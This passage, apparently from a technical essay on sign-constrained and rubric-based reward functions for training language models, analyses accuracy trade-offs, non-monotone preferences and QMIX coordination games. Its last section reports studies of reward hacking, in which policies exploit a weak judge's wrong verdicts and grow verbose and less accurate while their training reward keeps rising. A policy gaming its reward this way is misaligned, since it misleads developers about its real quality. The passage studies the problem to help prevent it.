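| COMPAS (reoffending), accuracy | 4,937 | 4 of 13 | 68.8% ± 0.2 | 69.3% ± 0.1 | 69.5% ± 0.1 |
| Loan default, accuracy | 418,697 | 5 of 28 | 65.2% ± 0.1 | 65.44% ± 0.03 | 65.4% ± 0.1 |
| Blog comments, error | 47,302 | 8 of 276 | 0.158 ± 0.001 | 0.160 ± 0.001 | 0.149 ± 0.001 |
| Chest X-rays, accuracy | 4,484 | 2 of 4, plus an image | 66.3% ± 1.0 | 70.0% ± 1.4 | – |

Every competing model in these benchmarks is also monotone, including the version of XGBoost. The results can show which monotone design works best, but they don't measure how much accuracy a model loses by being monotone.

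Even the ranking of designs is uncertain. The spread across runs reflects the randomness of training but not the choice of test cases. COMPAS has only 1,235 test cases, so an accuracy near 69% has a standard error of about 1.3 points, more than the gap between any two designs in the table. Accuracy also depends on implementation. A plain network with non-negative weights scored 67.3% on COMPAS in Liu and colleagues' tests and 69.3% in those of Sartor and colleagues, who used sigmoid units.

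The constraint also has little opportunity to reduce accuracy on these datasets. On COMPAS, a slope-limited network with 37 parameters did at least as well as a certified network with 23,112. If such a small model is enough, the data probably contain few complicated patterns that a constraint could suppress. In the blog data, the constraint applies to only 8 of the 276 inputs.

The choice of inputs also favours the constraint. Researchers constrained inputs whose direction of effect they believed they already knew, such as the number of earlier convictions in COMPAS or the credit score in the loan data. Engineers at Google chose constraints to match the directions they expected or wanted. Gupta and colleagues accordingly limit their claim of no trade-off with accuracy to cases where monotonicity is a good assumption.

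Reward designers, by contrast, choose desiderata by listing what a good response should have, whether or not annotators have consistently rewarded it. If annotators favour sycophantic answers, a reward function constrained not to favour sycophancy will predict their choices less accurately, and designers intend that loss. The small losses in accuracy on the credit and recidivism data therefore do not show that the loss will be small for a reward model.

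### What a short list of criteria costs

Even without sign constraints, a rubric reward also loses information, because it reduces a response's text to a dozen or so scores. If a sign-constrained rubric reward predicts preferences less accurately than an ordinary reward model, the list of criteria may be the cause rather than the sign constraints.

Go and colleagues left their weights unconstrained, so they measured only the effect of using criteria. They compared their criteria-based rewards with a standard reward model built on Flan-T5-XL. A smaller model wrote 16 responses to each prompt, and they used each reward to select the best. Claude 2, a language model that had no part in the scoring, then compared the selected response with a random one from the same 16. They ran the test on HH-RLHF and SHP, a dataset of replies to online posts.

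| Reward | Win rate, HH-RLHF | Win rate, SHP | Agreement with reference, HH-RLHF | Agreement with reference, SHP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria scored by GPT-3.5 | 81.0% | 67.2% | 0.997 | 0.981 |
| Criteria scored by Flan-T5 | 74.2% ± 3.4 | 58.0% ± 4.5 | 0.926 | 0.928 |
| Standard reward model | 58.8% ± 3.0 | 56.4% ± 3.7 | 0.665 | 0.057 |
| Reference model | 82.9% ± 5.0 | 61.9% ± 6.0 | – | – |

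The win rates with a ± come from ten rounds of sampling, and the GPT-3.5 figures from one. On HH-RLHF, the criteria clearly beat the standard model even with the same Flan-T5 model as the judge. On SHP, their difference was well within the margin of error.

The last two columns test how well each reward works for selecting responses. Go and colleagues treated a reference reward model as the truth and fitted each reward to training comparisons labelled by that model. They then selected the response with the highest fitted reward from larger and larger sets, and checked whether the reference score of the selected responses rose with the fitted reward. A correlation of 1 means that the two always rose together. The standard model on SHP showed almost no relationship. The sets went up to 256 responses, except for the GPT-3.5 version, which the researchers tested only up to 16, so its near-perfect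 figures come from an easier test.

They also fitted each kind of reward twice, on separate halves of the data, then used one fit to select responses and the other to score them. When the rewards used criteria, the second fit scored the selected responses almost as highly as the first, and about 500 comparisons were enough for the two fits to agree. With standard models, the two fits' scores diverged.

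This is probably because 14 weights can fit little noise, whereas the standard model adjusted billions of parameters. The robustness did not depend on correct signs, since the Flan-T5 version had three wrong ones.

Most of the advantage did not come from combining criteria either. The helpfulness rating alone had a win rate of 70.7%, compared with 75.4% for six criteria and 74.2% for all 14 inputs, and none of these differences is clearly larger than the sampling error. Go and colleagues suspect that their dataset was too small for the standard model, while the judge could use what it had learned in its own training. The reference model's result supports this explanation. It is an ordinary reward model without criteria, but its developers trained it on much more data, and it did about as well on HH-RLHF as the GPT-3.5 version.

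These results date from 2023, with weak models and a language model in place of human evaluators. They suggest that when comparisons are scarce, using a short list of criteria reduces accuracy only slightly, or even improves it. With hundreds of thousands of comparisons, a standard model would probably do much better than the one tested here.

### Criteria and experts found by training

The accuracy of a rubric reward also depends on whether its writers thought of the right criteria. In 2025, Bravansky and colleagues automated the search for criteria. Their method proposes yes-or-no features and keeps those that best help a language model reconstruct the original texts. A reward built on these features was about as accurate and robust as one built on human-written features.

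A sign constraint is harder to justify when features are discovered automatically. Someone who chooses "factually correct" as a feature has already decided that more of it is better, but a discovered feature such as "uses a numbered list" comes with no preferred direction. Designers would have to review each discovered feature and either give it a direction or leave it unconstrained.

Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) dispensed with written criteria altogether in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*. They studied rewards that combine several "experts", each of which gives the response its own score:

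R(x, y) = π₁(x)r₁(x, y) + … + πₖ(x)rₖ(x, y)

Here rⱼ is the score from expert j. The weights πⱼ depend on the prompt x, are never negative and add up to 1. For a given prompt, the reward is therefore monotone in every expert's score. But the experts have no stated meaning, so monotonicity does not protect readability or any other desired quality.

With ordinary training, the experts behaved almost alike and their weights were nearly equal for every prompt. A sparse version added three penalties to the training. The first favours giving most of the weight to a few experts on each prompt, the second favours using all the experts about equally across prompts, and the third penalises correlation between the experts' scores. The experts then specialised in recognisable tasks, such as competition mathematics or summaries.

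The table shows accuracy on two preference datasets and on a test of adaptation to new preferences, such as humour or scientific rigour. For that test, the researchers adjusted only the weights of the two mixtures, using 50 examples of each new preference.

| Reward | SHP | preference-700K | New preferences | Gain from the 50 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 70.71% | 83.52% | 45.15% | – |
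| Ordinary mixture of experts | 72.88% | 84.82% | 53.47% | 9.57 points |
| Sparse mixture of experts | 70.18% | 83.78% | 72.10% | 25.81 points |

The sparse mixture was 2.7 points less accurate than the ordinary one on SHP and 1.0 point less accurate on the larger dataset. Interpretability therefore still reduces accuracy slightly, as the paper's title indicates. Wang and colleagues attribute the loss on SHP to the weights, which often aren't highest for the best expert on a broad topic. In exchange, the sparse mixture has a much larger gain from adaptation, since separate experts are easier to recombine than overlapping ones.

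Two other interpretable rewards lost far more accuracy, scoring 75.72% and 60.43% on preference-700K. Both rely on a sparse autoencoder, which re-expresses a language model's internal activity as a small number of active features. The loss in accuracy therefore depends heavily on how developers make a reward interpretable, and none of these figures measures the loss from fixing the direction in which an input affects the reward.

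### What a guaranteed direction tells a reader

If a reward is monotone in readability and two responses have the same scores on everything else, the one with the higher readability score will not receive a lower reward. A reader can conclude this without seeing any data, and it holds for every response the policy could write. No other quick check gives this assurance for a lattice or neural network, because plots of one input at a time can look correct while the function breaks the rule elsewhere.

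The monotonicity guarantee adds less to the interpretability of a linear reward, because the sign of each weight already shows its direction. For example, the Flan-T5 reward's negative weight on readability shows that it penalises readability. The guarantee still prevents weights from cancelling each other, as that reward's weights on readability and ease of understanding almost do. In a monotone reward, improving several criteria together always raises the reward at least as much as improving any one of them alone, so a reader can interpret each positive weight without checking whether another weight offsets it.

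The constraint also changes weights that it does not directly restrict. Suppose the scores for readability and ease of understanding correlate at 0.8. If a constraint raises the readability weight from −0.120 to zero and the weights other than these two stay the same, the weight on ease of understanding falls from 0.124 to about 0.03. The data show that these two ratings from this judge add little to the reward's predictions once it accounts for the other scores. Someone who saw only the constrained weights might conclude that annotators are indifferent to clear writing, which is a broader claim than the data support.

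Liu and colleagues found some evidence that the constraint can make a network's internal workings easier to interpret. They trained networks to tell two handwritten digits apart, with all the visual information passing through two units. The constraint required one unit to count only towards the first digit and the other only towards the second. They then deleted the 5% of pixels that mattered most to one unit. In the constrained network, this turned a 2 into something like a 7, so the unit had picked out the strokes that distinguish the digits. In the unconstrained network, the deletion hardly changed how the image looked. Accuracy on normal images was almost the same with and without the constraint, and the constrained networks were more robust to images altered to cause errors. However, the visual examples cover only three pairs of digits.

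Gupta and colleagues say that, in their experience, guaranteed monotonicity helps users trust a model. They did not measure this, and users can trust a model without understanding it.

### Testing whether people can read the weights

Dervovic and colleagues tested understanding directly by surveying AI researchers and practitioners at JPMorgan. Of the 46 people who responded, 36 completed enough of the survey to be included. Each participant saw small two-input models, along with their weights, an example input and the resulting output. They then had to predict whether a change to one input would raise or lower the output, and by roughly how much.

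Half of the models were logistic regressions, in which the effect of a weight on the probability depends on the starting probability. With a weight of 1.61, adding one unit to an input raises a 10% risk to 36% and a 25% risk to 62.5%. The other models were straight-line approximations of the same regressions, in which adding one unit always changes the output by the same amount until it reaches 0 or 1.

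Many participants worked out that the sign of a weight gives the direction of the change. They were slightly better at identifying the direction with linear models than with logistic models, by between 3 and 16 percentage points. The gap was between 23 and 50 points for the size of the change. When asked about size with logistic models, participants most often answered "don't know", followed by wrong answers, and only a few answered correctly.

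The survey did not test a sign constraint, since its models had both positive and negative weights. It suggests that people can find the direction of an effect in a small linear model without one, and that their main difficulty is judging the effect's size, which the constraint does not help explain. Rewards fitted with the Bradley-Terry formula have the same problem. A weight of −0.120 lowers the chance of winning by 3 points when the two responses are evenly matched, but by only about 1 point when the chance was 90%. With 80 or 90 overlapping criteria, even the direction may be hard to judge, since nobody can hold all the other scores fixed while reading a response.

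### A comparison that would settle more

The most useful experiment would fit one criterion-based reward with and without sign constraints, using the same scores and comparisons, and then train a policy against each version. Go and colleagues did not fit a constrained version. Gaebler and colleagues fitted both versions and trained policies with each, but their test concerned gender stereotypes, where the list of criteria accounted for most of the effect.

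When a sign constraint sets a weight to zero, the fit is the same as if that criterion had been removed. Go and colleagues came close to testing such a constraint when they removed four inputs from the Flan-T5 version, including all three with negative weights. The win rate hardly changed, which suggests that a constraint would have reduced overall quality only slightly. But they only selected among 16 finished responses and did not check whether the selected text had become easier to read.

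That reward would make a good test case because its readability weight is clearly wrong. Besides measuring overall quality, researchers would need people, or a judge that played no part in the reward, to rate the readability of each policy's output. If the unconstrained policy wrote less readable text and people liked its answers no better, the constraint would have been worth a small loss of accuracy on the original comparisons. If both policies wrote equally readable text, the negative weight would have been a harmless by-product of overlapping scores.

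The experiment would have to be larger than the earlier ones. With standard errors of about 3 points on each win rate, only a gap of 9 or 10 points between the two versions would be clearly distinguishable from noise. If people truly preferred one policy's answers 53% of the time, researchers would need roughly 2,200 direct comparisons to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

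## When real preferences are not monotone

A small loss of accuracy may be acceptable when a constraint corrects an error. But if people actually prefer less of some quality, the constraint makes the reward wrong, and collecting more data won't fix it. Many of the negative weights in earlier sections came from correlation between scores, but the exceptions below would remain even if a judge scored every criterion perfectly.

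### How more can be worse

Some qualities are best at a middle level. An answer can have too little detail, or so much that readers miss the point. Too little hedging can mislead readers, and too much can leave an answer with no definite claim. Politeness can also become padding.

For other qualities, the right direction depends on the request. A warm tone may help someone who has just lost a job but be out of place in a contract clause. Preferences may be monotone within each type of request, but if the reward has no input for the type, its weight on warmth reflects only the mix of requests in the training data.

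Criteria can also be good only in combination. A monotone lattice can represent this unless meeting one criterion alone is worse than meeting neither. Suppose average approval is 0.6 for a plain answer, 0.2 for one with undefined technical terms, 0.5 for one with unnecessary definitions, and 0.9 for one with technical terms and their definitions. The closest monotone rewards are 0.4, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9. The best answer still ranks first, but adding undefined technical terms to a plain answer doesn't lower its reward, and adding unnecessary definitions raises it.

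Finally, people may want opposite things. Suppose that as detail increases, approval rises from 0.1 to 0.9 among 60% of users and falls from 0.9 to 0.1 among the other 40%. Average approval rises from 0.42 to 0.58, so a monotone reward fits the average well. A policy trained on it would give everyone detailed answers, and 40% of users would strongly dislike them. Removing the constraint would not help, because the reward needs information about the user as an input.

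### What the data show about length and tone

In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained ordinary reward models on part of HH-RLHF, then fitted a small network to predict the reward from response length alone. The resulting curve rose almost in a straight line for short responses, flattened for longer ones, and in some cases dipped slightly for very long ones.

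That shape suggests that a medium length is best, but the curve shows a model's rewards rather than people's approval, and long responses may differ from short ones in ways other than length. Zhao and colleagues treat the whole curve as a bias and retrain the reward model so that its output no longer correlates with the curve. If part of the curve reflects a real preference for enough detail, the retraining removes that part too.

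There is better evidence that correctness peaks at a middle length. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) compared several solutions of different lengths for each mathematics problem. Very short and very long reasoning were both less accurate, though the shortest solution was correct for more than 60% of questions. Correctness is not the same as preference, but people who care about correct answers would have a reason to dislike both extremes.

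Preference data often favour longer answers. In the data Zhao and colleagues used, annotators chose the longer response 58% of the time. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that the preferred answers to clinical questions were systematically longer, even when they were no better on safety-critical criteria. A preference for length in the data is therefore weak evidence that longer answers are better.

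Sometimes the data cannot separate length from quality. *JudgmentBench* (2026) compared outputs deliberately generated to differ in quality, and the longer output was also the better one in 99.3% of comparisons. A reward function fitted to such comparisons could depend only on length and lose almost no accuracy.

The average effect of tone on preference can be close to zero. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, found that preference in HH-RLHF had a correlation of 0.017 with positive sentiment and −0.007 with polite wording. Annotators may still care about tone. If warmth raised approval by 0.3 on personal requests and lowered it by 0.3 on an equal number of technical ones, its average effect would be zero. The same could happen if users preferred a moderate level of warmth, or if some liked warmth and others disliked it.

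Oprea and Bâra also argue that features with weak individual effects can matter in combination. Refusals, for example, were about equally common among chosen and rejected responses, at 72–73%. But when they added refusal, length, toxicity, and prompt-response similarity together to reward models that otherwise read only text, the best model's AUC rose from 0.74 to 0.84.

The experiment gives only limited support for interactions among the features. Adding one feature at a time raised the AUC to 0.77 for length, 0.80 for toxicity, 0.76 for refusal and 0.79 for similarity. These gains sum to 0.16, more than the joint gain of 0.10, so the features seem to overlap more than they reinforce each other. They may still interact with the text, since a refusal is right for some prompts and wrong for others. The experiment did not add sentiment or politeness, so it does not show whether tone matters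 in combination with other features.

### Five levels of detail

A small example shows what a monotone reward does with a best middle value. Suppose people rate equal numbers of answers at five levels of detail, and average approval is 0.2, 0.6, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2. Isotonic regression finds the non-decreasing values with the smallest total squared error. Its standard algorithm, pooling adjacent violators, replaces neighbouring values that are in the wrong order with their average:

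1. Level 4 is below level 3, so pool them: (0.9 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.75.
2. Level 5 is below 0.75, so add it to the pool: (0.9 + 0.6 + 0.2) / 3 ≈ 0.567.
3. The pool is now below level 2, so add that as well: (0.6 + 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.2) / 4 = 0.575.
4. Level 1, at 0.2, is below 0.575, so stop.

| Level of detail | Average approval | Best non-decreasing fit | Straight line fitted to levels 1–3 |
|---|---|---|---|
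| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.575 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.575 | 0.92 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.575 | 1.27 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.575 | 1.62 |

The fitted reward is the same at the best level and at the worst excess, so any other term that favours length, however small, makes the excess score higher. If another criterion adds 0.01 per level, the total reward is highest at level 5, where approval is 0.2, compared with 0.9 at the best level.

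Such terms are common. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), language models judged medical answers. On one set of questions, doubling an answer's length was associated with ranking 1.31 places better and scoring 0.59 higher on the rubric, after controlling for the question, the judge, the model that wrote the answer and the answer's position. If a judge's scores for accuracy or helpfulness also rise with length, they will push the policy towards level 5.

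A linear reward does slightly worse on this example. Approval is symmetric around level 3, so its correlation with detail is zero, and the best weight on detail is also zero. The reward therefore doesn't discourage answers with too much or too little detail.

If the annotators had seen only the first three levels, approval would rise from 0.2 to 0.9, and a monotone reward would fit perfectly. A straight line through these data predicts 1.62 at level 5, which is impossible for an approval rate and eight times the true value. Isotonic regression is usually extended beyond the data by holding the last value constant, so it would predict 0.9 for every level above 3. Dropping the monotonicity constraint would not help, since the best unconstrained line is the same.

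A few examples of excess are not enough to correct a monotone fit. With 100 ratings at each of the first three levels and 10 at each of the last two, the fit gives levels 3, 4 and 5 the same value, about 0.82. A table with one unconstrained value per level would show the fall to 0.6 and 0.2, though imprecisely. Before constraining a criterion, developers can have a language model write answers with far too much of it, then ask people to rate those answers.

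### Coordination games and QMIX

The closest controlled evidence on how a monotone model handles non-monotone data comes from multi-agent learning in which several agents share one payoff. A joint value function predicts the total future payoff from a combination of actions. *QMIX* (2018) builds this function from each agent's own utilities, using a mixing network with non-negative weights, so the joint value never falls when one agent's utility rises. If each agent chooses the action with its own highest utility, the resulting combination also has the highest joint value.

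The original paper acknowledges that such a network cannot exactly represent a game in which one agent's best action depends on what another does at the same time. *QTRAN* (2019) introduced a small game of this kind. Each cell in the table gives the true payoff, followed by the QMIX estimate reported in *Weighted QMIX* (Rashid, Farquhar and colleagues, 2020).

| | Second agent plays A | Second agent plays B | Second agent plays C |
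|---|---|---|---|
| First agent plays A | 8 (−12) | −12 (−12) | −12 (−12) |
| First agent plays B | −12 (−12) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) |
| First agent plays C | −12 (−12) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) |

The agents should both play A, for a payoff of 8. But A is good for one agent only if the other also plays it, and a monotone joint value requires each agent to rank its actions the same way whatever the other does. With the monotone value estimates, both agents avoid A and get 0.

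Rashid and colleagues present the estimates as the best monotone fit when every combination counts equally, but another monotone function fits this game better. The estimates are off by 20 for one combination and exact for the rest, so their total squared error is 400. A function with a value of 8 when both agents play A and −6 otherwise is also monotone, if each agent's utility is highest for A. Its total squared error is 8 × 36 = 288, and it leads to the right choice. The monotonicity constraint alone therefore can't explain the wrong choice, and the way the network is trained must also matter.

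Experiments by Hu, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Monotonicity*, fit this explanation. Their agents usually chose the actions with the highest current utility and occasionally tried others, so the network rarely saw both agents play A. In a version of the game with a payoff of 12 in place of 8, QMIX again estimated −12 for the best combination. They also tested a second game:

| | Other agent plays A | Other agent plays B | Other agent plays C |
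|---|---|---|---|
| One agent plays A | 12 (0.1) | 0 (0.1) | 10 (4.1) |
| One agent plays B | 0 (0.1) | 0 (0.1) | 10 (4.1) |
| One agent plays C | 10 (5.6) | 10 (5.6) | 10 (10.0) |

Here QMIX settled on C for both agents, which pays 10, and estimated the best combination at 0.1 instead of 12.

*MAVEN* (2019) points out that a value function can be inaccurate and still lead to good decisions, because only the top choice has to be right. Several repairs rely on this. QTRAN learns an unrestricted joint value and a transformed version that agrees with it on the best combination of actions. Weighted QMIX keeps the monotone function but gives less weight to errors on inferior combinations, or on those it already overestimates. Rashid and colleagues prove that the best combination gets the highest estimate if the weight on those errors is small enough. A later method, QPLEX, requires monotonicity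 only in the part of the value that compares actions.

Hu and colleagues removed the constraint, and their network learned both payoff tables correctly. They prove, only for games with a single state, that when agents choose nearly greedily, training drifts away from any perfect fit in which the agents' individually preferred actions do not form the best combination. Their method also beat QMIX, QTRAN and QPLEX on several StarCraft and simulated football tasks. In those tests, however, it also used a different update rule and a bonus for exploring unfamiliar states, so the missing constraint may not explain the whole gain.

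All of this concerns value functions, not rewards. QMIX uses the constraint to make it easy for agents to act separately, not to encode a belief about what is good. The comparison is also limited because QMIX learns the utilities and can give a middle action the highest one, whereas a reward designer fixes the order of the criterion scores in advance. QMIX could therefore easily fit the five-level example, but a monotone reward cannot. Reweighting would not help that reward either. Even if level 3 counted ten times as much as each other level, the best fit would give levels 3, 4 and 5 the same value.

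The second difference is that Hu and colleagues' agents observe the true payoff of each combination they try, which corrects the network. A policy trained on a fixed reward receives only that reward, so removing the constraint does not by itself lead to this correction.

### Restating the criterion as closeness to a target

Designers can often keep a monotone reward by changing the criterion. If d is the level of detail and t is the best level, the new score is

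s = −|d − t|

With t = 3, the five levels score −2, −1, 0, −1 and −2. Approval is 0.2 at a score of −2, 0.6 at −1 and 0.9 at 0. It rises with the new score, so a monotone reward can fit it exactly.

The designers have to know the target, and the formula treats equal distances above and below it as equally bad. If they set t = 4 by mistake, the best monotone fit gives a reward of 0.6 to level 4, about 0.57 to levels 2, 3 and 5, and 0.2 to level 1. A policy would then choose level 4, where approval is 0.6. This is better than the worst excess, but the constraint prevents any amount of data from moving the optimum back to level 3.

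A fixed target for detail also makes little sense, because a yes-or-no question needs less detail than a request for a tutorial. Developers can instead ask the judge how well the amount of detail suits the request. The judge then has to choose the target, and a judge that favours long answers may set it too high.

### Splitting the criterion in two

Another option is to replace "detail" with two criteria, "enough detail" and "not too long". In the five-level example, the levels could score 1, 2, 3, 3 and 3 on the first criterion and 3, 3, 3, 2 and 1 on the second. Approval then rises with each score when the other stays fixed. Even a linear reward with a weight of about 0.36 on each score matches all five approval rates to within 0.03. Gaebler and colleagues similarly scored harsh and soft feedback separately.

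*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a dataset of more than 40,000 comparisons, applies a similar rule to human annotation. Annotators rate verbosity from 1 to 5, where 3 means an adequate length for the request, but under the guidelines this rating should usually not directly affect which response they prefer. Instead, they penalise a short answer for incompleteness if it omits something important, and a long one for poor clarity if it contains irrelevant details. When two answers seem tied, they slightly prefer the shorter one.

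The guidelines treat complexity the same way. An answer scores lower on completeness if it is too basic for the request, and lower on clarity if it is too technical for an average reader. Annotators still considered length, and 31.2% of their written justifications contained words such as "concise", "detailed" or "verbose".

Splitting a criterion in two sets the direction of each part but not their relative weight. Go and colleagues' reward already had separate ratings for having enough detail and for not being too long. Both weights were positive under both judges, so neither would have violated a sign constraint. But the weight on detail was about three times the weight on avoiding excess length under Flan-T5, and about 15 times under GPT-3.5. If a rewrite gains one standard deviation on the detail rating and loses one on the length rating, the reward still rises, by 0.163 under Flan-T5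 and 0.219 under GPT-3.5. Designers who want to limit length effectively may need to set a minimum weight for the length rating as well as a sign.

The split also depends on the judge detecting when an answer is too long. If it gives nearly every answer full marks for "not too long", the only remaining incentive is to add detail.

### Letting the direction depend on context

When the right direction varies between requests or users, the reward needs an input that identifies the context. The constraint can then differ by context, for example by requiring warmth to raise the reward in personal conversations and leaving its effect unconstrained elsewhere. Zhao and colleagues mention a related method, ALBM, which analyses the prompt and adjusts the reward accordingly.

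*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) uses a sparse autoencoder to find interpretable features in preference data. Giving each annotator separate weights on the subjective features improved predictions of that annotator's choices. But designers should not personalise every criterion. Movva and colleagues also found that users of LMArena, a public site for comparing models, tend to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic content. Designers may want to fix the direction for safety while letting the direction for style vary between people.

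A reward model that is given a user's preferences may not use them well. For *EVALUESTEER*, Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025) built 288 synthetic user profiles with opposite tastes in verbosity, reading difficulty, confidence and warmth, along with different moral and cultural values. Six models chose which of two responses suited a given user. The best model scored below 75% when given the full profile, but above 99% when given only the relevant preferences.

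The second figure is partly a result of how the researchers chose the test items, because they kept only conversations on which GPT-4.1 chose correctly using the relevant preferences. The gap still shows that models struggled to find what mattered in a profile with about 200 statements of values. Without a profile, most of the models favoured verbose answers, although Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured concise ones. A model that misses the relevant preference may therefore default to its own fixed preference.

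Following a stated preference too closely can also do harm. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) tested models with a stored note that the user likes short answers. The share of decision-critical items included in their answers fell from 88% to 70% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, from 96% to 89% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, and from 94% to 87% for GLM-5.3 Flash. The models cut optional items more heavily, and most of the loss came from shorter answers overall. These models were writing answers, not scoring them, but a reward that favours brevity for some users could encourage the same omissions. A hard constraint on including critical information, with a large enough minimum weight, would let length vary between users while still penalising omissions.

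Fitting separate weights for each context also leaves less data for estimating each set. With five types of request, 20,000 comparisons average 4,000 per type, and rare types may have very few. The signs of the weights are then most uncertain for the rare types, which are also the ones designers know least about.

### Fitting the peak

Designers can also drop monotonicity for one criterion and let the data determine the shape of its effect. Multi-criteria decision analysis, which helps people choose between options that differ on several measures, often uses an additive value function:

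V = v₁(s₁) + v₂(s₂) + … + vₖ(sₖ)

Each v is a separate curve. Analysts usually require the curves to rise or fall throughout, but they can let one rise and then fall for a measure such as room temperature, where both extremes are bad. A common form has straight segments between fixed points, like a lattice calibrator without the ordering rule. If one curve is not monotone, the others still can be, so a reward could peak at some level of detail and still never fall as factual accuracy rises.

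A single-peaked curve is the simplest non-monotone choice. To fit one, developers can try each level as the peak, fit non-decreasing values up to it and non-increasing values after it, and keep the version with the smallest error. In the five-level example, this puts the peak at level 3 and matches every approval rate.

This method needs ratings on both sides of the peak. If the data stop at level 3, a curve that peaks there fits as well as one that keeps rising. Designers can require the reward to fall beyond some level, but this relies on their own judgement, as a monotone constraint does.

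Flexible curves also make false peaks more likely. Suppose true approval stays at 0.9 from level 3 onwards, and developers have 50 yes-or-no ratings at each level. Measured approval will be at least 0.1 lower at level 5 than at level 4 about 7% of the time, by chance. With 80 such criteria, the same test on each would produce about five false drops. Developers can reduce the problem by penalising changes in slope, or by allowing a peak only where they had a reason to expect one before seeing the data.

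## What happens when a policy is trained against a monotone reward

A monotonicity guarantee constrains how the reward responds to the criterion scores, but not how a policy raises those scores during training. Rubric rewards are a good test of how much the guarantee helps. Their writers usually decide in advance whether each criterion counts for or against a response, so the reward is monotone in every verdict and no regression can reverse a sign. In experiments from 2026, policies trained on such rewards still got worse in important ways.

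### Rubric rewards with fixed signs

Each item in a rubric is a statement about the response. Its weight wⱼ is positive if the statement describes a desirable quality and negative if it describes a fault. A judge sets gⱼ to 1 if the statement is true of the response and to 0 otherwise. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, combine the verdicts like this:

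R = [ Σ wⱼgⱼ over desirable items + Σ |wⱼ|(1 − gⱼ) over faults ] / Σ |wⱼ| over all items

The reward lies between 0 and 1. If the judge changes one verdict from 0 to 1, the reward rises by |wⱼ| / Σ|wⱼ| for a desirable item and falls by the same amount for a fault, whatever the other verdicts are.

Suppose a parent writes "My baby has a fever", and the rubric has five items:

| Statement | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
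|---|---|---|---|
| Explains when to seek urgent care | 5 | true | false |
| Names a common cause | 2 | false | true |
| Suggests fluids | 2 | false | true |
| Suggests recording the temperature | 2 | false | true |
| Recommends an unnecessary test | −4 | false | false |

Answer A gets (5 + 4)/15 = 0.60 and answer B gets (6 + 4)/15 ≈ 0.67. Every weight has the right sign, and urgent care has the largest weight, but answer B scores higher even though it omits urgent care.

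Another common version subtracts the penalties from the credits, divides by the sum of the positive weights and clips the result to between 0 and 1. The division doesn't change how answers to the same prompt are ranked. Clipping keeps the reward monotone but can make it flat. For example, an answer that earns no credit already scores 0, so adding the unnecessary test doesn't lower its score.

Developers can also show the judge the whole rubric and ask for one overall score instead of computing a weighted sum. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, compared the two approaches on medical and scientific questions. Their weighted sum gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and pitfalls 0.9. They worded the pitfalls positively, as in "avoids misinformation", so all the weights were positive. The overall score gave the best results. They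 describe fixed weighted sums as easier to control but sometimes brittle.

An overall score is not guaranteed to rise when an answer meets one more criterion. The judge could even lower it, perhaps because the answer has become longer. But the judge can also give no credit for padding, which a weighted sum cannot do unless the rubric has an item for it.

### When the judge's verdicts are wrong

Mahmoud and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on 12,519 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on 19,806 science prompts. They used GRPO, a training method that samples several answers to each prompt and makes those with above-average reward more likely. All the weights in the reward were positive.

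In each field, they trained one policy with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and one with a strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three more capable models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers with the same rubrics, but its verdicts were not used in training. On answers from the untrained model, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria, while the strong judge agreed on 92.1% in both fields.

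Every 25 training steps, the researchers identified the criteria that the training judge had just started to credit. They calculated what share of these new credits, by weight, all three panel members rejected.

| Training judge | Field | Share of new credits the panel rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Medicine | rose from 39% to 65% |
| Weak | Science | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | Medicine | 15–21%, no upward trend |
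| Strong | Science | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, about two-thirds of what the policy was newly learning probably came from the judge's mistakes. With larger policies, of 14 or 32 billion parameters, the share again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

The panel can also be wrong. Its members matched the verdicts of medical and science experts about as well as the strong judge did, so some of the strong judge's apparent errors may be the panel's. The weak judge did worse than all of them. The main finding is also supported by an outside test, HealthBench, which is a set of medical conversations with physician-written criteria. The policy trained with the weak judge improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then slipped to 0.277 by step 450. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 0.316.

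Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by type of mistake. In 36.0% of cases, the answer met only part of a compound criterion, such as one of two required points. In 34.6%, the judge credited something the answer left unstated, and in 29.4% it accepted a related but different point. The proportions were nearly the same for both judges, although the weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes.

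A sign constraint cannot correct these mistakes, and they do not show up in the training reward. With the weak judge, the training reward kept rising until the end of training, while the reward based on the panel's verdicts peaked partway through.

Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal for when to stop training that needs no outside judge. They had the policy answer with the rubric in view, then measured how much less probable those answers became when they removed the rubric. This gap narrowed as the policy improved. It closely tracked the panel-based reward, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97 within each run, and was smallest within 100 steps of that reward's peak. However, they ran each configuration only once.

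### When the rubric leaves something out

Part of the problem remained even with better verdicts. Mahmoud and colleagues used the panel to compare the medical policy trained with the strong judge against the original model. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it applied the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it judged the answers without the rubric.

The judges without a rubric also rated each answer from 1 to 7:

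| Quality | Original model | Trained policy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
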